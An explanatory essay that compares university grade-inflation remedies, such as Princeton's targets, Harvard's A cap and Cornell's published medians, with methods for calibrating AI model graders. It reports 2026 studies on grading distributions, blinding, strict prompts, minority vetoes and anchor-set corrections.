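Princeton's faculty dropped the target in 2014. Town Topics' *Faculty Committee Advises Princeton To Change Grade Deflation Policy* (2014) reports the committee's view that the targets were too often mistaken for quotas and added to students' stress. Each department became responsible for its own standards. Daniel Marlow, a physics professor, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that "absent a numerical target, it will be hard to avoid an upward drift". The Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025* reports that 66.7% of grades were in the A range.

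Clarence Rowley, who chaired the 2014 committee, told Cipriano (2026, *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight*) that leaving the matter to departments may have been "overly optimistic". But the end of the target may not explain the whole rise. Grades also rose at universities that never had a target, and a Princeton economics professor told Cipriano that students now have far more resources for producing excellent work.

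Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 for a firmer limit, which restricts As to 20% of the students in a course plus four more, starting in autumn 2027. The extra four raise the percentage of As most in small classes. A seminar of 10 students can have six As (60%), while a lecture course of 150 can have 34 (23%), by the figures in Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026) discusses a proposed cap at Yale.

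Harvard's cap on As does not limit A-minuses, so instructors can comply without using the rest of the scale. A class of 80 with 20 As and 60 A-minuses would average about 3.75, far above Wellesley's ceiling. The cap would separate the best work from the rest but would not spread out the remaining grades.

A more basic objection is that a cap limits the number of As without defining what work deserves one. If next year's class does better work, a cap will still allow it the same number of As. GBH's *Harvard limits number of students who get A grades* (2026) reports that critics of Harvard's plan call it an arbitrary quota. Princeton CITP's *Princeton likely to rescind grade deflation policy* (2014) points out that supporters of limits often assume that grades are too high and that students are no better than they used to be.

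A cap can also change what a grade measures. In 2024-25, 150 of the 152 courses in Harvard's theatre, music and studio art departments would have exceeded the new limit, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). To justify lower grades, the acting teacher Peter Simpson now gives more weight to attendance, punctuality and weekly writing. He doesn't yet know how to grade a student who does badly on these but performs brilliantly.

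### Giving a model the expected distribution

A developer can tell a model grader what share of the work should receive each grade. This didn't work when Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate chief executives by quintile, even when it rated several at once.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger version with GPT-4.1. The model scored the severity of 86 patients' injuries from 1 to 4, the persuasiveness of 500 essays from 1 to 6, and the relevance of 500 products to a search from 0 to 2. In one condition, software repeatedly rewrote the prompt to bring the model's scores closer to the true distribution. In another, it started from the written scoring rules that came with each task.

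The researchers also built a system called Attune, which enforces a distribution instead of asking for it. A model compares pairs of items, and Attune then looks for the set of scores that minimises

weight × comparisons contradicted + departures from the target number of items at each score

The table shows how often each method gave exactly the right score.

| Method | Information provided | Injuries | Essays | Products |
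|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Task description only | 36% | 12% | 54% |
| Prompt | True distribution | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Prompt | Written scoring rules | 78% | 41% | 56% |
| Attune | Task description only | 60% | 18% | 56% |
| Attune | True distribution | 58% | 61% | 64% |
| Attune | Written scoring rules | 86% | 58% | 62% |

With either method, the distribution greatly improved the essay scores but helped much less elsewhere. For injuries, written rules were far more useful. A distribution shows how many patients belong in the most severe group, but the grader still needs a standard to work out which ones.

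The large gain on essays may have come from correcting harshness. Sunkavalli tested 11 models on essays from the same task, and all 11 marked them below the human average. A distribution can correct a grader that is too harsh as easily as one that is too lenient.

Chopra and colleagues took their distributions from the correct scores, which a developer grading new work doesn't have. An old distribution can be misleading when the work improves. If a grader must fail 30% of answers, a new model that gets everything right will still score 70%. Developers can avoid this by mixing answers from old and new models and applying the distribution to the whole pool.

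In training, GRPO already grades on a curve by comparing each answer with others to the same question. A fixed distribution makes least sense for approving an agent's actions. The share of dangerous actions varies, so a quota would block safe actions when few are dangerous and allow dangerous ones during an attack.

Changing the scale might also make grades more informative. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models' average scores agreed best with the human averages on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale. Raters could use fractions on all three, so the shorter scale didn't force them to give coarser marks. The best scale varied between tasks, so a developer would need to test the scales for each use.

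### Publishing graders' averages

Cornell University decided in 1996 to put grades in context by publishing the median grade for each course online and on students' transcripts, according to *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009). An employer could then see whether an A was rare or common in a course. The medians went online in 1998 and onto transcripts in 2008, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Student's Plea for Grade Transparency* (2024).

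Students could read the medians too. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Finds Median Grade Reports Lead to Inflation* (2007) reports that researchers found that visits to the website rose sharply when students were choosing courses, and that students favoured courses with high medians. This preference raises the average grade even if no instructor becomes more lenient. In *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (2005), Bar and Zussman predicted that the most talented students would be less drawn to lenient courses, presumably because they can expect good grades anywhere. Cornell has since removed medians from transcripts, according to the blog NeuroDojo (2024).

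Showing averages to instructors can cause a different problem by compressing grades. Occidental College in California began sending its instructors the campus-wide average grades each semester. *Information and Inflation* finds that grades then rose by 0.08 points more in courses with below-average grades than in courses with above-average grades. Instructors who learned that they were strict seem to have started grading more like their colleagues.

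Researchers can publish the same kind of information about model graders. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives the average score from each of five graders on five criteria. Gemma 4 31B had the highest average on every criterion. Readers can allow for this when they see a score from Gemma, but a developer who wants a high score could use the figures to choose Gemma as the grader. No experiment here measures how often this happens. Developers could rule it out by committing to a grader before seeing any scores.

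Harvard's other reform avoids Cornell's problem because the university will award honours and prizes using a student's average percentile rank within courses instead of the grade average. A lenient course then gives no advantage if it raises everyone's grade equally. Comparing AI models only when the same grader has marked them all has a similar effect, but the grader can still favour one of them.

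### Moving the marking elsewhere

The clearest success with human graders was in New York, where teachers stopped raising exam scores that fell just short of a pass mark when the marking moved to teachers from other schools. The new markers had similar training and used the same pass marks, but they didn't have the same connection to the students.

A developer can break a similar connection by moving a model's work into a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 distinguished its working fixes from its faulty ones much better when they came in a new message. The change takes little effort and requires no other model.

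Using a different model as the grader can also help, but the new grader has faults of its own. New York's teachers knew which students had failed, so removing their motive to help was enough. A model grader, however, may be lenient because it missed a mistake, and another model may miss it too.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, 14 models checked programming feedback, and all of them missed the same 26% of the invalid comments. If each model had caught a quarter of the invalid comments and their errors had been independent, all 14 would have missed a given invalid comment only about 2% of the time (0.75 multiplied by itself 14 times).

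Majority voting caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues instead tried a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 graders call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of invalid comments and still passed 95.5% of valid ones. If the graders' errors had been independent, with each grader catching 25% of invalid comments and passing 96% of valid ones, the same rule would have caught about 48% of invalid comments and rejected almost no valid ones.

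The veto was much better at estimating a model's overall score. Jain and colleagues compared the estimated and true shares of valid comments for six models. The largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst individual grader, 4.8 for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto. The researchers calculated the last two figures after repairing many verdicts that graders had returned in the wrong format. Without the repairs, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, while the veto's performance hardly changed. But the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number of votes, and another task might need a different number.

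### What blinding can and cannot remove

A developer can blind a model grader by deleting the author's name, university and CV, any label that attributes the work to a person or a machine, and any statement about the grade's consequences. Earlier experiments found that such details can change grades and that graders' explanations rarely mention them, so deleting them is safer than telling the grader to ignore them.

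The same approach works for earlier verdicts. Hiding another model's decisions from GPT-4.1 nearly doubled the share of mistakes it corrected.

Blinding doesn't help when the grader is generous to everyone. Jain and colleagues hid which model had written each comment, but their graders still passed most of the invalid ones. The instructions attributed every comment to a "Teaching Assistant", which may have made the comments seem more trustworthy. Repeating the experiment without naming any author would show how much of the leniency came from that title.

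A model grader can also identify an author from the work itself, as GPT-4o-mini did with some published papers. Graders can favour their own answers even when these are unlabelled, so deleting labels wouldn't remove self-preference. Rewriting every answer in a uniform style might reduce this bias, but could also introduce or hide mistakes.

Removing names also leaves in place any appeal within the work itself, such as a claim that an expert has approved it. A developer would have to find and delete each one. Because a name can be useful evidence of quality, blind grades may be fairer to unknown authors but less accurate on average.

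### Telling graders to be stricter

Urging faculty to grade more strictly has had mixed results at universities. Harvard's share of As fell after Claybaugh urged restraint, although instructors also knew that a committee was preparing formal proposals. She has since asked faculty to treat the new cap as an "absolute maximum" a year before it takes effect. Princeton has relied on departments to maintain their own standards since 2014, and its grades have kept rising.

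A developer can put the exhortation directly into a model's instructions. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues tested this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), using an exam in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Two people had independently marked each of the 570 students' programs, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The researchers compared each model's marks with the average of the two human marks.

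The neutral instructions described the grader as a "strict but fair teaching assistant". The harsh version replaced this with three sentences that called the grader a "HARSH teaching assistant", told it to give the lowest defensible score to any faulty work, and banned partial credit for tasks that didn't run correctly.

The harsh version raised the average error of 14 of the 17 open models to at least 8 points, about three times the difference between the human markers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost every student zero. Larger models were not consistently less affected. Leading commercial models did better, but their errors also grew. The table includes a second exam, a machine learning test worth about 65 points that 1,038 students took.

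| Grader | Vision exam, neutral | Vision exam, harsh | Machine learning exam, neutral | Machine learning exam, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | 4.30 | 5.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | not tested |

Habibullah and colleagues then changed one part of the instructions at a time. The word "HARSH" had little effect. On three models, the sentence containing it changed the average error by less than two points, while adding the two sentences about withholding credit raised the error to between 20 and 26 points. Mistral Small 24B still gave almost no marks when the researchers replaced "HARSH" with "FAIR" but kept those two sentences.

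The ban on partial credit conflicted with the marking guide, which awarded it. In two sets of results that the researchers read by hand, 20% and 43% of the programs that scored zero had explanations listing partial credit they had earned. This suggests that some models followed the guide in their explanations and the ban in their scores. But this conflict can't fully explain the damage, because the harsh version did even more damage in all five model families tested when the researchers removed the detailed breakdown of marks from the instructions.

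On the machine learning exam, the harsh version made ten of the 17 open models less accurate and seven more accurate. With neutral instructions, 15 of the 17 had graded this exam too generously, so the harsh version offset some of their leniency. It tended to help the more generous models more (the correlation between a model's original generosity and the change in its error was −0.73).

A strict instruction therefore shifts grades by an amount the developer can't predict, and it doesn't necessarily improve the grader's judgment. A grader can also be too harsh. GPT-5.4 marked the vision exam about 4.5 points too low, and telling it to be lenient reduced its average error from 4.69 to 2.69.

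Besides urging human markers to be strict, testing organisations usually have new markers score sample essays that already have agreed marks, then discuss any differences.

Models can learn from scored examples too. Chopra and colleagues gave their prompt-rewriting software one correctly scored example for each possible score. Accuracy rose from 36% to 46% on injuries and from 12% to 31% on essays, but stayed at 54% on products.

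Habibullah and colleagues also trained five small open models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from the two exams. After training, all five agreed with the human markers at least as well as another human marker did. The harsh instructions changed their average error by at most 0.32 points, compared with up to 20 before training. Training on one exam also improved marking on the other, but both exams involved programming, so this doesn't show that training would help with essays or legal advice.

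### Correcting grades against human marks

A developer can correct the grader's scores instead of changing the grader. The simplest method uses an anchor set, a small sample of work with trusted grades. If the grader scores this sample 100 points too low on average, the developer adds 100 points to all the grader's other scores.

Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays by drawing random anchor sets and checking the corrected scores on 400 other essays. The table shows the typical error (the root-mean-square difference from the human mark), averaged over the 12 models, on a scale of 0 to 1000.

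| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add or subtract a fixed amount | 10 | 167 |
| Add or subtract a fixed amount | 30 | 162 |
| Add or subtract a fixed amount | 100 | 160 |
| Also stretch or shrink the scale | 100 | 154 |
| Match the full distribution of human marks | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays are enough to get most of the possible gain because the developer estimates only one number, the average gap. Matching the full distribution requires estimating many more numbers, and with 100 essays the result partly reflects chance variation in that sample.

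Anchor sets are especially useful when a developer replaces the grader. Correcting each version with 100 essays reduced the false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1 points on average. The error for a single school could be larger, depending on which essays it chose, but 95% of the remaining errors were within 13 points.

The correction can't remove disagreements about individual essays. The typical error has two parts, which combine as follows:

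typical error² = average gap² + remaining error²

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points and an average gap of 189. Removing the whole gap would leave an error of about 153. Nova 2 Lite had an error of 165 and a gap of only 23, so the same correction would leave its error at about 163. Having a model mark each essay several times and averaging the results makes the mark more stable, but the average is still wrong in the same direction.

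These remaining errors matter when the grade decides whether someone passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with the human markers but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. Correction with 100 anchor essays reduced this share to 10% but raised the share of wrong passes from 1% to 16%. Nova Lite still reached the wrong decision on about a quarter of the essays, so Sunkavalli advises against letting any of the 12 models make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

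A fixed correction also fails when leniency depends on the quality of the work. In *PRAIB* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, DeepSeek gave more scores of 7 and 8 than human reviewers did, but also more scores of 2. Subtracting a point from every score would correct some of the high scores but make the low ones less accurate. The study concludes that scores from DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen would need normalising or matching to the human distribution before they could replace human scores. Even that would correct only how many papers receive each score, not their ranking.

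For graders that only pass or fail work, Jain and colleagues developed a correction based on the earlier formula for the observed pass rate. Each of 14 models had judged comments from all 14, which gave 196 pass rates. The team then estimated each model's true share of valid comments and each grader's true positive and true negative rates by finding the values that best fit those pass rates.

Pass rates alone cannot reliably distinguish generous graders from excellent comments. Without human labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one model's comments, it was about as accurate as the minority veto. With labels for five models' comments, its estimates for the sixth were off by an average of 1.2 points.

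That result is less impressive than it sounds, because five of the six models had similar true scores, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that the sixth model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. The method halves that error, but it needs labels for thousands of comments, while Sunkavalli's correction needs only 10 to 100 essays.

The method also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model it judges, which Fiedler's results contradict. A new model whose mistakes are unusually hard to spot could still receive an inflated score. Because the method corrects only the overall pass rate, it can't identify which comments the grader wrongly passed. A developer could use it to report a fairer benchmark score, but not to correct the individual grades used in training or to catch a dangerous action.
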